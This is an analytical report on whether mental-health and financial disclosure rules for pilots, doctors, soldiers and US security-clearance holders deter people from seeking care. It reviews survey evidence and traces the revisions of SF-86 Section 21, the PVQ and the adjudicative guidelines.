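In North American surveys, many pilots report having avoided health care or withheld health information. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots* (Minoretti, 2025) summarises a survey by Hoffman and colleagues of 3,765 US civilian pilots. For fear of losing their medical certificates, 56.1 per cent had avoided health care and 26.8 per cent had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire. Nearly half (45.7 per cent) had sought informal care. In a Canadian survey of 1,405 pilots, 46 per cent had avoided or delayed care for a symptom.

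These figures cover all health care, so they include pilots who ignored a bad back as well as those who ignored depression. Many people in other jobs also put off seeing a doctor, and neither survey compares pilots with them. The US pilots named their certificate as the reason, but people aren't always good judges of their own motives. The surveys are good evidence that avoidance is common among pilots, but weaker evidence of how much of it the medical rules cause.

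Offering support does not necessarily overcome the fear of disclosure. Cross, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Pilots' Perceptions of Mental Health Issues*, interviewed 21 US airline pilots, all of whom believed that reporting any mental-health issue could threaten their licence. Seventeen would not use the help their company offered, and most distrusted its confidentiality. The one pilot who had used the employee assistance programme, after a bereavement, was grateful for it but still expected to wonder whether the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, would find out. Another advised colleagues to "become John Doe" and pay for treatment themselves. A third described an examiner who suggested rechecking an answer before the examination was over, so examiners may sometimes help keep problems off the record. Because the pilots volunteered through online forums,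 their unanimity probably overstates the fear across the profession.

Pilots' fear is well founded. According to Minoretti, applicants for a US medical certificate must disclose any mental-health treatment from the previous three years. A pilot who takes one of the approved antidepressants must be stable and free of symptoms on a constant dose for six months before the FAA will consider a special certificate. In the earlier model, *p*, the chance of losing months of flying, is therefore close to 1 for a pilot who starts one of these drugs and reports it. For a clearance holder with a psychological issue on file, the chance of an adverse decision on any ground was below 1 per cent, although delays may be much more common.

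Unreported illness sometimes contributes to crashes. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* (Vuorio, Budowle and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the official reports on 202 fatal US accidents in 2015. In ten of them (5 per cent), investigators had concluded that a disease or drug the pilot had not reported to an examiner caused or contributed to the accident. Eight or nine of the ten involved psychiatric problems, substance abuse or treatment for them.

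Eight of the ten flights were in general aviation, which is mostly private flying, one was an air taxi and one was agricultural. None was an airline flight. Four of the pilots had taken amphetamine or methamphetamine, and someone who hides recreational drug use isn't necessarily avoiding treatment. Several others had taken prescription drugs for anxiety, depression or psychosis, so a doctor had presumably treated them. The study is therefore evidence of concealment more than of untreated illness. It also can't show that pilots concealed conditions because they feared losing their certificates, or how many pilots with unreported conditions flew safely that year.

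The Germanwings co-pilot who deliberately flew his aircraft into the French Alps in 2015 had severe depression. He too had sought care, seeing several doctors, and hidden it from the airline. French investigators then recommended clear rules on when doctors should notify the authorities. Vuorio and colleagues support a duty to notify, but accept that pilots who expect a breach of privacy may not seek necessary care. Norway has required all doctors to notify since 1982, and its aviation authority reports only about five notifications a year. This could mean that few Norwegian pilots are unfit to fly, or that unfit pilots avoid doctors.

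### Doctors

Doctors offer a better test of whether the rules themselves deter people, because US states license doctors separately and ask different questions. Some ask whether an applicant has ever had or been treated for a mental illness. Others ask only about conditions that currently impair the applicant's work, and a few don't ask about mental health at all.

*Medical Licensure Questions and Physician Reluctance to Seek Care for Mental Health Conditions* (Dyrbye, West and colleagues, 2017) matched licensing forms collected in 2016 with a 2014 survey of 5,829 doctors. The survey asked a hypothetical question, reproduced in Albert's (2021) journal-club summary: if doctors needed treatment for depression, substance use or another mental-health problem, would concerns about their licence make them reluctant to seek it? Nearly 40 per cent said yes.

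The table shows how the answers varied by form. The percentages come from the literature review *Do Medical Licensing Questions on Health Conditions Pose a Barrier to Physicians Seeking Treatment?* (2022). A "mild" form asks only about current impairment or does not mention mental health.

| Forms in the doctor's state | Doctors reluctant to seek care |
|---|---|
| Initial and renewal forms both mild | 36.6% |
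| Only the renewal form mild | 41.0% |
| Only the initial form mild | 43.2% |
| Neither form mild | 42.0% |

Doctors in states where neither form was mild were more often reluctant than those in states where both were, by 5.4 percentage points (odds ratio 1.21, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.07 to 1.37). Even if the wording of the forms caused the whole gap, rewriting every intrusive form would reduce reluctance only from 42 per cent to about 37.

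The true effect could be larger or smaller than the five-point gap. Some states may have changed their forms in the two years between the survey and the collection of the forms, and some doctors don't know what their form asks. Both would make the effect look too small. But states with mild forms may also differ in other ways that explain part of the gap, such as how harshly their boards treat doctors who become ill. The study has thousands of doctors but fewer than 50 states with both forms, so a few unusual states could account for much of the gap. The result suggests that the questions cause the reluctance, but can't establish it.

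Campaigners have overstated the finding. The policy brief *Medical Licensure Disclosure Requirements Risk Physician Mental Health & Patient Safety* (Kim, Bohnert and colleagues, 2026) states that doctors in states with mental-health questions had 21 per cent higher odds of forgoing treatment. Dyrbye and colleagues asked doctors whether they would be reluctant to seek treatment in an imagined case, not whether they had forgone it. At the levels of reluctance reported, 21 per cent higher odds means that doctors in those states were about 15 per cent more likely to express reluctance.

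Fear of disclosure can also persist in states that don't ask about mental health. Tamminga and Tomescu (2021), in *Medical student knowledge and concern regarding mental health disclosure requirements*, surveyed students at a medical school in one such state. According to the 2022 review, 45 per cent believed that disclosing a current diagnosis or treatment could affect their licence. Many of these students may go on to work in states that do ask, so the belief isn't necessarily mistaken. But it would help explain why doctors in states with mild forms are nearly as reluctant as doctors elsewhere.

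Doctors seem to conceal mental illness much more often than the forms' rules would explain. The 2022 review describes a survey of female doctors in which only 6 per cent of those with a diagnosis or treatment for mental illness had disclosed it to their state, though some of the others may have had no duty to do so. Seventy-five per cent of respondents agreed that questions about any past diagnosis or treatment had affected their decisions about seeking care.

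Worry about licensing is only one of several barriers to seeking care. *Stigma and barriers to seeking mental health care among emergency department providers* (White, Harris and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 43 doctors and other clinicians at one US hospital. Lack of time was the most common barrier, at 72 per cent, followed by privacy at 49 per cent. Worry about licensing and the expectation that treatment would not help were each at 37 per cent. The sample is tiny, but the results illustrate how a survey about licensing alone can miss other barriers.

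Some doctors do face penalties, as some clearance holders do. *Patterns in Actions Against Physician Licenses Related to Substance Use* covers 5,032 actions against US doctors from 2004 to 2020, or about 300 a year. Actions for psychological impairment were less common than those for substance use, but both were more likely than other actions to carry an indefinite penalty. The count covers only the most severe cases and excludes doctors who disclosed a condition and kept working, so it can't be used to estimate the risk of disclosure.

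A better study would follow doctors while their state changed its form, as many states have done. Douglas, Sharpe and colleagues (2023), in *Mental Health Questions on State Medical License Applications and Evaluation of Updates*, found that in 2020, 39 of 54 boards limited the questions on their initial forms to conditions that impair a doctor's work. In 2022, 47 of 55 did so, after twelve boards had adopted the limit and five had dropped it. Renewal forms lagged behind, with only three of the 55 meeting all four recommendations of the national federation of medical boards. By February 2026, according to Kim and colleagues, 43 boards had removed intrusive questions.

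Because boards changed their forms at different times, and some later undid the changes, researchers could check whether doctors' use of therapy rose after each change compared with states that had not yet changed their forms. No published study appears to have done this. Douglas and colleagues examined only the forms. Kim and colleagues report that organisations with grants under a 2022 federal law on clinicians' mental health cut burnout by 37 per cent, but they give no comparison group, and the grants paid for more than changes to licensing forms.

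Removing a question from one process may also shift the fear of disclosure to another. According to the American Medical Association's *Yes, it's OK for doctors to seek mental health care when needed*, doctors used to name state licensing as their main reason for avoiding care. As states changed their questions, the top concern became hospital credentialing, in which a hospital decides whether a doctor may practise there. If the fear did shift in this way, a study of licensing reform alone could find little benefit even where the old questions had done harm.

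### Nuclear-weapons staff

The US military uses the Personnel Reliability Program to decide who is fit to work with nuclear weapons, and it keeps assessing people for as long as they do the job. Military medical staff must tell the commander or other official who makes the decision about conditions, treatment or medication that could affect a person's reliability. That official can take the person off nuclear duties until the matter is resolved. A pilot can see a psychologist without the examiner finding out, at least for a while, but for someone in the nuclear forces, seeing a military doctor can amount to telling their employer.

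In 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces after a scandal over missile officers cheating in tests. When he announced the results, he described a culture of micromanagement and over-inspection. People who feel distrusted by their superiors could well be slower to tell a military doctor about a problem. But a review of management can't establish how many staff avoided care, or whether they did so more often than other troops. The argument that the programme deters people from seeking help is therefore based mainly on how its rules work, and the best measurements come from soldiers and sailors outside it.

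### Do people report less when they give their names?

All the surveys above depend on people explaining their own behaviour. A more direct test is to give similar people the same questions, with and without a space for their names, and compare the answers.

For *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (2012), Fear, Seddon and colleagues surveyed British forces in Iraq in early 2009. They alternately handed out two versions of a questionnaire, one anonymous and one that asked for name, date of birth, service number and addresses. Of 612 people approached, 611 took part, 315 anonymously and 296 with their details. Of the studies here, this one best supports a causal claim. Alternate allocation isn't truly random, but the groups were similar in age, rank and combat experience, and the result changed little when the researchers adjusted for the one clear difference,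 the mix of services.

*Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*, in Psychiatric News, describes a larger but less controlled comparison that Warner and colleagues ran in 2008. They invited 2,500 members of a US Army brigade leaving Iraq to complete an anonymous survey as well as the routine health screening, which goes on a soldier's medical record. Both used the same questions on depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and suicidal thoughts. Of those invited, 1,712 took part.

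| Group and measure | Named form | Anonymous form |
|---|---|---|
| British: probable PTSD | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| British: PTSD symptoms just below that threshold | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| British: symptoms of common mental disorders | 18.1% | 22.9% (difference not significant) |
| US: depression or PTSD | 4.2% | 12.1% |
| US: suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| US: concern about family conflict | 5.4% | 8.6% |

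The British PTSD result is large in relative terms, but it rests on only 15 probable cases in the anonymous group and 5 in the named group. If two of the 15 had scored slightly lower, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. Fear and colleagues also made many comparisons without correcting for their number, which raises the odds of a chance finding. The pattern is still believable because the group just below the PTSD threshold showed a similar gap.

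The study was too small to settle whether people hide common mental disorders, such as depression and anxiety, when they have to give their names. It found no statistically significant difference between the groups, but the gap was 4.8 percentage points, larger in absolute terms than the gap for PTSD. With about 300 people in each group, the data are compatible with no effect and with a gap of more than ten points.

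Fear and colleagues also asked about 11 reasons for not seeking care, and anonymity clearly changed the answers on only three. People were more likely to say anonymously than by name that they would look weak (46.6 per cent against 34.2), that seeking help would be too embarrassing (41.6 against 32.5) and that leaders discouraged the use of mental-health services (9.3 against 4.6). Almost the same share said that seeking care would affect their career (41.8 per cent anonymously and 41.1 by name). People seem to find it easier to admit to a career fear than to shame, so surveys that collect names may understate stigma relative to the fear of losing a job or a clearance.

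The US gap is larger in absolute terms and is unlikely to be due to chance. Any differences between the volunteers and the soldiers who declined can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 788 soldiers who declined had been free of symptoms, the anonymous rate across all 2,500 would have been about 8.3 per cent, twice the rate on the routine form.

The US study is closer to real screening than the British one, but it can't isolate the effect of giving a name, because the routine form also led to a follow-up examination and possibly a referral. Many soldiers also wrongly believed that a positive result would delay their return home, which gave anyone longing to leave Iraq a strong reason to tick "no", even without any fear for their career. The British researchers promised both groups that commanders would not see their answers and that nobody would be referred for care, so their study shows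 how giving a name can affect answers that carry no official consequences.

*Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis* compared the health forms that US troops filled in before deploying to Afghanistan in 2007 with the diagnoses already in their medical records. More than half of those with a recent mental-health diagnosis gave no sign of it on the form. Only 48.2 per cent of them said yes when asked whether they had sought mental-health care in the past year. They had all seen a clinician, so the omissions again suggest that people concealed treatment rather than failed to seek it. Some may have forgotten, or may not have thought of a brief visit as mental-health care. The military also already had the diagnoses on file, so hiding them would make little sense unless the troops assumed that nobody would check.

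Together, the two anonymity studies are good evidence that people disclose less when an answer can be traced to them. Neither study tracked who went to a clinic, so they don't show that anyone avoided treatment as a result. It is plausible that people who hide symptoms on a form would also avoid seeing a therapist, and the pilot surveys support this, but no experiment here tests it.

### How closely these jobs resemble cleared work

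Pilots are a poor comparison for cleared staff who want ordinary counselling. A US pilot has to disclose treatment that the federal minimum rules would let a clearance holder keep private, and starting an antidepressant can ground a pilot for months. The figure of 56 per cent for pilots who had avoided health care therefore shouldn't be applied to engineers with clearances. Pilots are a closer match for cleared people with conditions they must report, such as a drinking problem or a psychiatric hospital stay, especially where reporting could keep them from useful work for months.

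Doctors are probably the closest match overall. Most of them face a small chance of a very large penalty, the rules differ between the bodies that judge them, and many people misunderstand what those bodies ask. The Leidos survey found a similar mix of willingness to disclose and worry about the consequences among people considering cleared work. Doctors' experience suggests that rewriting a question on the clearance form would help somewhat, but much of the fear would remain, at least for a few years. Doctors can find work with other employers more easily than many cleared employees can, but they would lose that advantage if they lost their licence.

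Soldiers and nuclear-weapons staff follow the same government security rules as clearance holders, and many hold clearances themselves. But they often depend on their employer for medical care, and a commander can learn about a problem in ways that a civilian contractor's manager can't. A civilian with private insurance can seek counselling with less risk that their employer will find out, so estimates from the military may overstate how much cleared civilians hide.

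None of these studies tests automated record checks. Pilots, doctors and soldiers were deciding how to answer a question from an examiner, a licensing board or an army form, so their experience is most relevant to self-reporting duties and the five-yearly questionnaire. An automated search of credit and criminal records doesn't require employees to answer anything. It might deter people much less, or it might worry them more because they can't see what it has found.

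## Have changes to the clearance rules made it safer to seek care?

Changes to the clearance rules have made it safer for most people in ordinary therapy to seek care. In 2010, someone who saw a therapist about depression had to name the therapist on the clearance form. On the government's 2016 version of the form, the same person can usually answer "no" to every mental-health question. People with a psychiatric hospital stay or one of a few serious diagnoses have gained much less, and some have to disclose more than before. Nobody seems to have published figures on treatment or disclosure before and after any of the revisions, so it is unknown whether more people got care as a result.

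### How the question narrowed

An older Defense Department questionnaire asked increasingly broad questions about mental health, according to ClearanceJobs. In 1964 it did not mention the subject. In 1981 the department began asking whether a person had ever been a patient in an institution devoted mainly to treating mental disorders. By 1990 it was asking about any treatment, at any time, for a mental or emotional "condition" or "problem".

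A later version of the SF-86 question, in the Office of Personnel Management's *Standard Form 86, Question 21* (2008), asked whether applicants had consulted a health professional about an emotional or mental-health condition, or been hospitalised for one, in the past seven years. It added two exemptions. Applicants could answer "no" if the counselling was strictly for marital, family or grief problems unrelated to their own violence, or strictly for adjusting after service in a combat zone. Neither exemption applied if a court had ordered the counselling. Anyone who answered "yes" had to name the clinician and sign a release for medical information. According to FEDweek's *Mental Health Treatment Question for Security Clearances Revised*, the agencies hoped to remove a possible deterrent to treatment.

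The word "strictly" limited the exemption. A widow whose grief had turned into depression, or a veteran whose combat stress had started to affect his marriage and his drinking, had to decide whether the exemption still applied and could be accused of lying if they guessed wrong.

In September 2012, while the Director of National Intelligence was reviewing the question about counselling, the Defense Secretary restricted the follow-up to a "yes" answer. His memorandum (Department of Defense, 2012) allowed an investigator to ask the clinician whether the person had a condition that could impair their judgement, reliability or ability to protect classified information. If the clinician said no, the questions had to stop. Security managers, commanders and supervisors could not ask about the counselling. The secretary also corrected the department's 2009 advice, which had told staff to expect an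 interview about how long their counselling lasted, why they sought it and how it turned out.

Interim guidance in 2013 added a third exemption, for victims of sexual assault. The instruction, reproduced in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2015), told victims to answer "no" if they had sought care strictly in relation to the assault.

To use any of the three exemptions, applicants had to decide for themselves why they had gone to a therapist. In 2015 the Defense Department's personnel-security research centre proposed that the question no longer depend on reasons. According to ClearanceJobs, it recommended asking only whether the person had ever received one of seven diagnoses, and whether they had been hospitalised for a mental-health condition in the past seven years. In November 2016 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, issued a rewrite that adopted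 much of this proposal. HPRC, a military health site, describes the change as a shift in focus from whether someone sought help to whether they have a condition that may affect their eligibility.

### What the 2016 form asks

Section 21 of the current SF-86 has five questions, which Jones, in *SF-86 Section 21*, sets out for applicants:

- 21A: Has a court or agency ever declared you mentally incompetent?
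- 21B: Has a court or agency ever ordered you to consult a mental-health professional? (An order from a military superior doesn't count.)
- 21C: Have you ever had a hospital stay for a mental-health condition?
- 21D: Has a health professional ever told you that you have any of seven conditions? They are bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder, delusional disorder, psychotic disorder, and the borderline and antisocial personality disorders.
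- 21E: Do you have a mental-health or other condition that substantially harms your judgement, reliability or trustworthiness, even if you have no symptoms today?

Depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress are not among the seven diagnoses. Only people who answer "no" to the other four questions see question 21E. According to a note beside it on the form issued by OPM (2016), they should answer "no" if their judgement is not substantially affected, even if their condition needs treatment. The note's examples include counselling after combat, sexual assault or marital trouble, so the old exemptions are now examples of a broader rule.

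The rewrite was in some ways harsher than the researchers' proposal. They wanted a seven-year limit on the hospital question, but the government set none. They also suggested no follow-up questions, but the rewrite requires people with a listed diagnosis to say whether they are in treatment and whether, in the past seven years, they changed, stopped or failed to start a prescribed treatment without consulting a medical professional. DCSA has reason to ask, since ignoring medical advice is common in cases that end badly. But the question also covers someone who stopped taking a drug because of its side effects and didn't tell a doctor.

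Applicants who answer "yes" to any question in Section 21 are asked to sign a medical release. According to Jones, the release lets investigators ask the clinician whether the person has a condition that could impair their judgement, how serious it is, what the prognosis is and when they were treated. It lasts up to a year and covers continuous vetting as well as the initial investigation. Applicants can refuse to sign, but the form warns that withholding requested information will count against them.

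Question 21E is the hardest to answer because people must assess their own judgement. Someone who is depressed may rate themselves too harshly, while someone in a manic phase may see no problem. Professional advice also conflicts. ClearanceJobs (2022) told readers to answer "yes" whenever they had any doubt about whether to disclose counselling or a hospital stay. Sean Bigley, a clearance lawyer writing for the same site in 2020, warned them against speculating or volunteering more than the form requests. His advice fits the note on the form better, and people in ordinary therapy who answer "yes" to be safe lose most of the benefit of the 2016 rewrite.

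### What the PVQ would change

The White House budget office approved the PVQ in November 2023. Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86* reports that OPM wanted to reduce stigma further, and that many of the new mental-health questions cover only the past five years. The Department of War makes a stronger claim, that the five-year limit replaces the old form's "have you ever" questions.

The published wording is more mixed. OPM's *Personnel Vetting Questionnaire* (2023) has mental-health questions for certain public-trust jobs. It asks about court-ordered consultations and hospital care only in the past five years, but still asks whether a person has *ever* been found incompetent or had any of the same seven diagnoses. It has no equivalent of 21E, so people don't have to assess their own judgement.

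The hospital question covers a shorter period but more events, including partial hospitalisation, emergency-room visits and evaluations that someone else required. Under the 2016 form, a person who spent three hours in an emergency room with a panic attack and then went home could reasonably say they had never had a hospital stay. Under the new wording, they would have to answer "yes" for five years. Applicants who answer "I don't know" to the diagnosis question must say whether they have ever believed they had psychotic symptoms, manic episodes, harmful impulses they couldn't control or a plan to hurt someone.

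Clearance applicants may see slightly different wording from the public-trust questions, which are in Part D. They complete Part C, which OPM reserves for people in sensitive positions. ClearanceJobs lists psychological health among the topics of both parts.

Very few people have used the new form, the PVQ. DCSA began an internal rollout in April 2026, starting with the five-yearly updates from people already in the system. The Performance Accountability Council counted just over 300 completed PVQs in the quarter to June. OPM's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions, Standard Form 86 (SF 86)* (2023) says 470,124 people fill in the old form, presumably each year, so the PVQ's share was probably well under 1 per cent. The council aims to use the PVQ for all vetting by September 2027. According to Jones, OPM proposed in July 2026 to renew the SF-86 without substantive change in the meantime.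 OPM's *Non-substantive Change Request* (2025) had changed the PVQ's wording on sex and gender but not its mental-health questions.

### How adjudicators judge the answers

The form determines what the government learns, and Guideline I determines what it makes of the answer. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), issued as SEAD 4, list five conditions that may raise a concern:

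- behaviour that casts doubt on a person's judgement or stability and may indicate a psychological condition, such as suicidal, paranoid or violent behaviour
- a qualified professional's opinion that the person has a condition that may impair their judgement or reliability
- an inpatient hospital stay, whether voluntary or involuntary
- failure to follow a prescribed treatment plan for a condition that may impair judgement
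- pathological gambling

Five others may mitigate it:

- treatment readily controls the condition, and the person has kept to the plan
- the person entered treatment voluntarily for a treatable condition and has a favourable prognosis
- a government-approved professional has recently found the condition under control or in remission, with a low chance of recurrence
- the condition was temporary and has passed
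- nothing indicates a current problem

A concern does not require a formal diagnosis, but adjudicators may not draw a negative inference from counselling alone. That protection is older than any of the revisions to the form, and Jones traces it to a 1995 executive order. The fear of seeking care therefore persisted for decades despite a rule meant to prevent it. The revisions reduced the number of people who had to rely on the rule, because someone who can answer "no" doesn't have to trust an adjudicator to apply it.

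SEAD 4 changed little. A government department that adopted the guidelines in December 2017 said in its notice in the Federal Register (2017) that differences from the previous version were not expected to change who was eligible. The guidelines do not seem to have been revised in 2025 or 2026. In summer 2026, two administrative judges, Harvey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00040*, and Harmonick (2026), in *Personnel Security Hearing*, were still applying the June 2017 text.

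Under the guideline, checking into a psychiatric ward is a listed concern, but it may also start to earn a person credit for entering treatment voluntarily. Jones notes that DCSA's public answers to common questions mention only involuntary stays, so anyone relying on them could be surprised to learn that a voluntary stay also raises a concern.

For people who already hold a clearance, adjudicators also consider whether they reported the problem voluntarily, told the truth, got help and followed professional advice. They can let someone keep a clearance with a warning or with measures to manage the risk. But they also consider whether to suspend eligibility while the case is open, and they resolve any remaining doubt against the person. The most rigid rule bars anyone found mentally incompetent from the most tightly restricted categories of information unless an agency grants a waiver.

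### Two people under the old and new rules

Suppose one employee sees a therapist every week for depression and does their job well. Another has bipolar disorder and went into hospital voluntarily during a severe episode. The table shows what each would have to disclose. The PVQ row uses the public-trust wording.

| Rule | Weekly therapy for depression | Voluntary hospital stay for bipolar disorder |
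|---|---|---|
| SF-86 from 2008 | Yes, if within seven years | Yes, if the stay or any consultation was within seven years |
| SF-86 from 2016 | No | Yes, with no time limit on the stay or the diagnosis |
| PVQ | No | The stay for five years, the diagnosis with no time limit |
| Self-reporting while cleared | Not in the federal minimum | Yes |

The employee with depression is much better off. Before 2016, no exemption clearly covered them, so they had to name their therapist and let an investigator call. Under the 2012 rule, that call should have ended after one question if the therapist had no concerns, but the employee couldn't be sure what the therapist would say. Since 2016, the form has given the investigator no reason to call. In the model from the first section, therapy now adds very little to *p*, the chance of a career penalty.

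The 2016 rewrite brought no such relief for the employee with bipolar disorder, and could even make things worse. Someone who had recovered and stopped seeing doctors eight years earlier could answer "no" on the old form, but would have to declare both the hospital stay and the diagnosis on the new one. A "yes" may also stand out more now that people with routine counselling no longer give the same answer. The PVQ would let the employee leave out the hospital stay after five years, but investigators would still learn of the illness from the diagnosis.

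Guideline I also treats the two employees differently. Counselling alone can't count against the first, but the second has a listed concern to overcome, most likely by sticking to treatment and getting a good prognosis. Few cases involving psychological issues end in an adverse decision, so this is often possible, but it can take years.

The case Harvey decided shows how long a clearance decision can take. The applicant had severe recurrent depression and spent four days in hospital in August 2020 after threatening suicide. He signed his clearance form in September 2021. A psychologist examined him for DCSA in June 2024 and concluded that his condition compromised his judgement. In May 2025, DCSA issued a statement of reasons that listed his hospital stays and his failure to follow treatment advice. He answered within two days but waited until March 2026 for a hearing. Harvey ruled in the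 applicant's favour in June 2026, almost five years after the applicant had signed the form.

The delay did not keep him out of classified work the whole time, because he had held a clearance for about two years by the time of the hearing. His history was also more serious than most, with suicide attempts and an arrest for threats when he was a teenager. It is still encouraging that he won despite the government psychologist's opinion, but the process is discouraging because he had to discuss the worst episodes of his life at a hearing.

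### Did the revisions change behaviour?

Some evidence shows that staff still feared for their clearances after the rules were revised, but none of it shows whether the fear became less common. In November 2009, 21 months after the first exemptions, two senior Pentagon officials wrote that civilian and military staff "still sometimes avoid or delay" care because of this fear. The officials gave no figures for how common this was.

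The military surveys described earlier come closer to a before-and-after comparison, and they show little change in fear of career damage between 2011 and 2015. The Pentagon's limits on questioning and the exemption for sexual-assault victims came between those dates. But the survey questions were about careers rather than clearances, and few respondents would have had reason to use the new exemption, so the surveys would probably have missed a real improvement.

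The 2016 rewrite was the largest change, but all the evidence on it dates from afterwards, mainly from DCSA's 2022 webinar poll and the 2023 Leidos survey. Both found that fear or misunderstanding persisted, but neither can show whether it had lessened, because there are no answers to the same questions from 2015 to compare with.

Michael Priester, the DCSA psychologist, believes the changes have reduced stigma. He told the Department of War that supervisors and security managers often describe people who report a condition as less apprehensive. He is well placed to hear this, but his impression is second-hand. It is also based on people who came forward, so it leaves out those who are still too afraid to report a condition.

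The effect is likely to be slow, partly because many clearance holders took years to see the new questions. Bigley wrote in 2020 that some were just seeing them for the first time, and that the unfamiliar wording made some long-serving staff anxious. Under a ten-year cycle, someone who filled in the old form in mid-2016 might not have seen the new one until 2026. Out-of-date information adds to the delay. An undated official page from the Military Health System, *Security Clearances and Psychological Health Care*, describes a question about counselling in the past seven years that is no longer on the form.

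The same delay could help researchers measure the effect. They could use health-insurance claims to check whether people were more likely to start therapy after first seeing the 2016 questions than colleagues whose next form was not yet due. Answers on the forms would not work, because a narrower question produces fewer "yes" answers even if behavior stays the same. The small differences between states with mild and intrusive medical-licensing forms suggest that any effect would be modest.

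### Do other disclosure rules cancel the gain?

Critics of the reforms can argue that a better form achieves little if the same information still comes out through employers, investigators and reporting rules. How far this is true depends on the health condition.

The objection about employers is the most relevant to ordinary therapy. Years after the rewrite, Bigley reported in ClearanceJobs that his office still regularly saw the old mental-health question on screening forms that agencies and contractors had drafted themselves. Applicants who answer truthfully reveal counselling that the government no longer asks about, and those who leave it out may later be accused of dishonesty. Bigley suggests pointing out that the question is obsolete, but admits that a vindictive employer may then find an excuse not to proceed. He gives no count, and people mostly go to a lawyer when they have a problem,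 so his cases don't show whether the practice is common or confined to a few careless offices. Agencies could fix it easily by withdrawing their own outdated forms and telling contractors to do the same.

Investigators' discretion matters mainly after someone answers "yes" to a mental health question. Bigley warns that clinicians often give guarded opinions for fear of being sued, and that a guarded opinion can cause an otherwise good application to fail. DCSA can also ask for medical records or an independent evaluation. The reforms have left most of this in place for people with a hospital stay or a listed diagnosis. Someone in weekly therapy for depression would normally face this scrutiny only if something else in the investigation raised a question about their health, or if their job required extra psychological screening, as some intelligence posts do.

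Jones lists five things that DCSA tells clearance holders to self-report between forms: findings of incompetence, court-ordered care, inpatient care, certain diagnoses and concerns about their own condition. These match the five questions on the 2016 form, so a person in ordinary counselling usually has nothing to report between forms either. The exceptions are people whose agencies add their own requirements and people who are unsure whether their condition counts as a concern.

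The reporting duty removes much of the benefit of the PVQ's five-year limit for anyone who goes into hospital while holding a clearance, because they must report the stay within days. Contractor staff also now submit a form every five years, so a question about the past five years still covers nearly all the time since their last form. The limit mainly helps new applicants whose hospital stay was more than five years ago, and it spares existing staff from describing the same episode again.

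Harmonick's decision shows what can happen when someone gets care and does not report it. An Energy Department employee with years of good appraisals went to hospital twice in September 2025 because of hallucinations and paranoia, staying overnight the second time. The department counted his failure to report the visits against him as a matter of personal conduct. He had also ignored an instruction not to seek a classified briefing, and the department accused him of misleading its psychologist, so the hospital visits alone do not explain why he lost his clearance. At the hearing he seemed unsure whether he should have reported what he called essentially an emergency visit of less than 24 hours. The PVQ's wording on emergency-room visits would remove that doubt from the form, but only by requiring more people who seek urgent help to disclose it.

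## Do vetted employees hide financial trouble?

Some vetted employees do hide financial trouble, but the published figures can't show how many. Automated checks find large numbers of problems that clearance holders had not reported, and financial problems are among the most common. Some of these people were hiding a debt, while others forgot or didn't know that they had to report it. An unpaid debt usually ends up in a credit file even if the debtor tells no one, so under continuous vetting most people have little to gain and a lot to lose by not reporting it.

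### Why debt is a security concern

Guideline F is the adjudicative guideline on finances. According to ODNI, people who are short of money are at greater risk of turning to crime to get it, and people who don't pay their debts may lack self-control or be unwilling to follow rules. Debt can also be a sign of gambling, drinking, drug misuse or a mental-health condition. Unexplained wealth is also a concern because it may come from espionage or another crime.

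The circumstances that can count against someone include being unable or unwilling to pay debts, spending beyond their means, committing fraud, failing to file or pay taxes, borrowing to gamble and hiding gambling losses. The guideline sets no amount of debt above which a person loses a clearance. Seven conditions can mitigate the concern:

- the problem is old or rare, or arose in circumstances unlikely to recur
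- the cause was largely beyond the person's control, such as job loss, illness, divorce or identity theft, and the person acted responsibly
- the person is getting counselling from a credible source, and the problem is clearly coming under control
- the person has started to repay creditors in good faith and is keeping to the plan
- the person has reasonable grounds to dispute the debt, and documents to support them
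- the unexplained wealth came from a legal source
- the person has agreed a plan with the tax authority and is following it

The second condition requires more than bad luck. Someone who loses a job may have a good explanation for the debt but not for ignoring their creditors afterwards. Most people can get counselling or set up a repayment plan, but these steps count for more after several months of payments than in the first week. Walsh and colleagues reassure applicants that a single overdue account is unlikely to disqualify them. Adjudicators worry more about a pattern of unresolved debts, and they may hold someone responsible for debts shared with a partner.

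Federal staff who missed bills because they went unpaid during the 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025 had a clear cause beyond their control. The guideline's examples of such causes don't include missed wages, but the list isn't exhaustive. A bill first missed when the shutdown began was about six weeks overdue when it ended, well short of the 120 days at which the federal minimum rules require a report. Staff who were already behind could have passed that limit.

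### What staff must report and what a credit check finds

Under ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), people with Secret clearances must report bankruptcy and any debt more than 120 days overdue. People with Top Secret clearances must report financial "anomalies" more generally, including garnishment (when a creditor takes money directly from someone's wages) and windfalls of $10,000 or more. They must give the amount and the reason. People can lose their clearance just for failing to report. Agencies may ask for more, and DCSA asks people to report when they can't meet their financial obligations, which could happen long before a debt is 120 days overdue.

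The table compares ODNI's minimum list with what a credit check would probably find, assuming that the lender reports to a credit bureau.

| Event | Reportable with a Secret clearance | Reportable with a Top Secret clearance | Visible in a credit check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment 60 days late | Not listed | Not listed | Usually |
| Debt more than 120 days overdue | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Bankruptcy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
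| Wage garnishment | Not listed | Yes | The unpaid debt usually is |
| Inheritance of $15,000 | Not listed | Yes | No |
| Gambling losses paid from savings | Not listed | Not listed | No |
| Credit counselling | Not listed | Not listed | Usually not |

Credit counselling is not on ODNI's list, so an employee who sees a debt adviser normally doesn't have to report it, whereas one who gets treatment for drinking does. Getting debt advice may also count in the employee's favour later. DCSA's *Voice of Industry* (2022), a newsletter for contractors, recommends credit counselling and employee assistance programmes, and urges readers not to hesitate to ask for help. So someone who avoids a debt adviser for fear of the security office has probably misunderstood the rules, unless their agency has added its own.

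Employees who stay silent can hide therapy much more easily than debt, which is consistent with the model in the first section. A default shows up within months in the databases that the government searches, while therapy doesn't appear in them at all.

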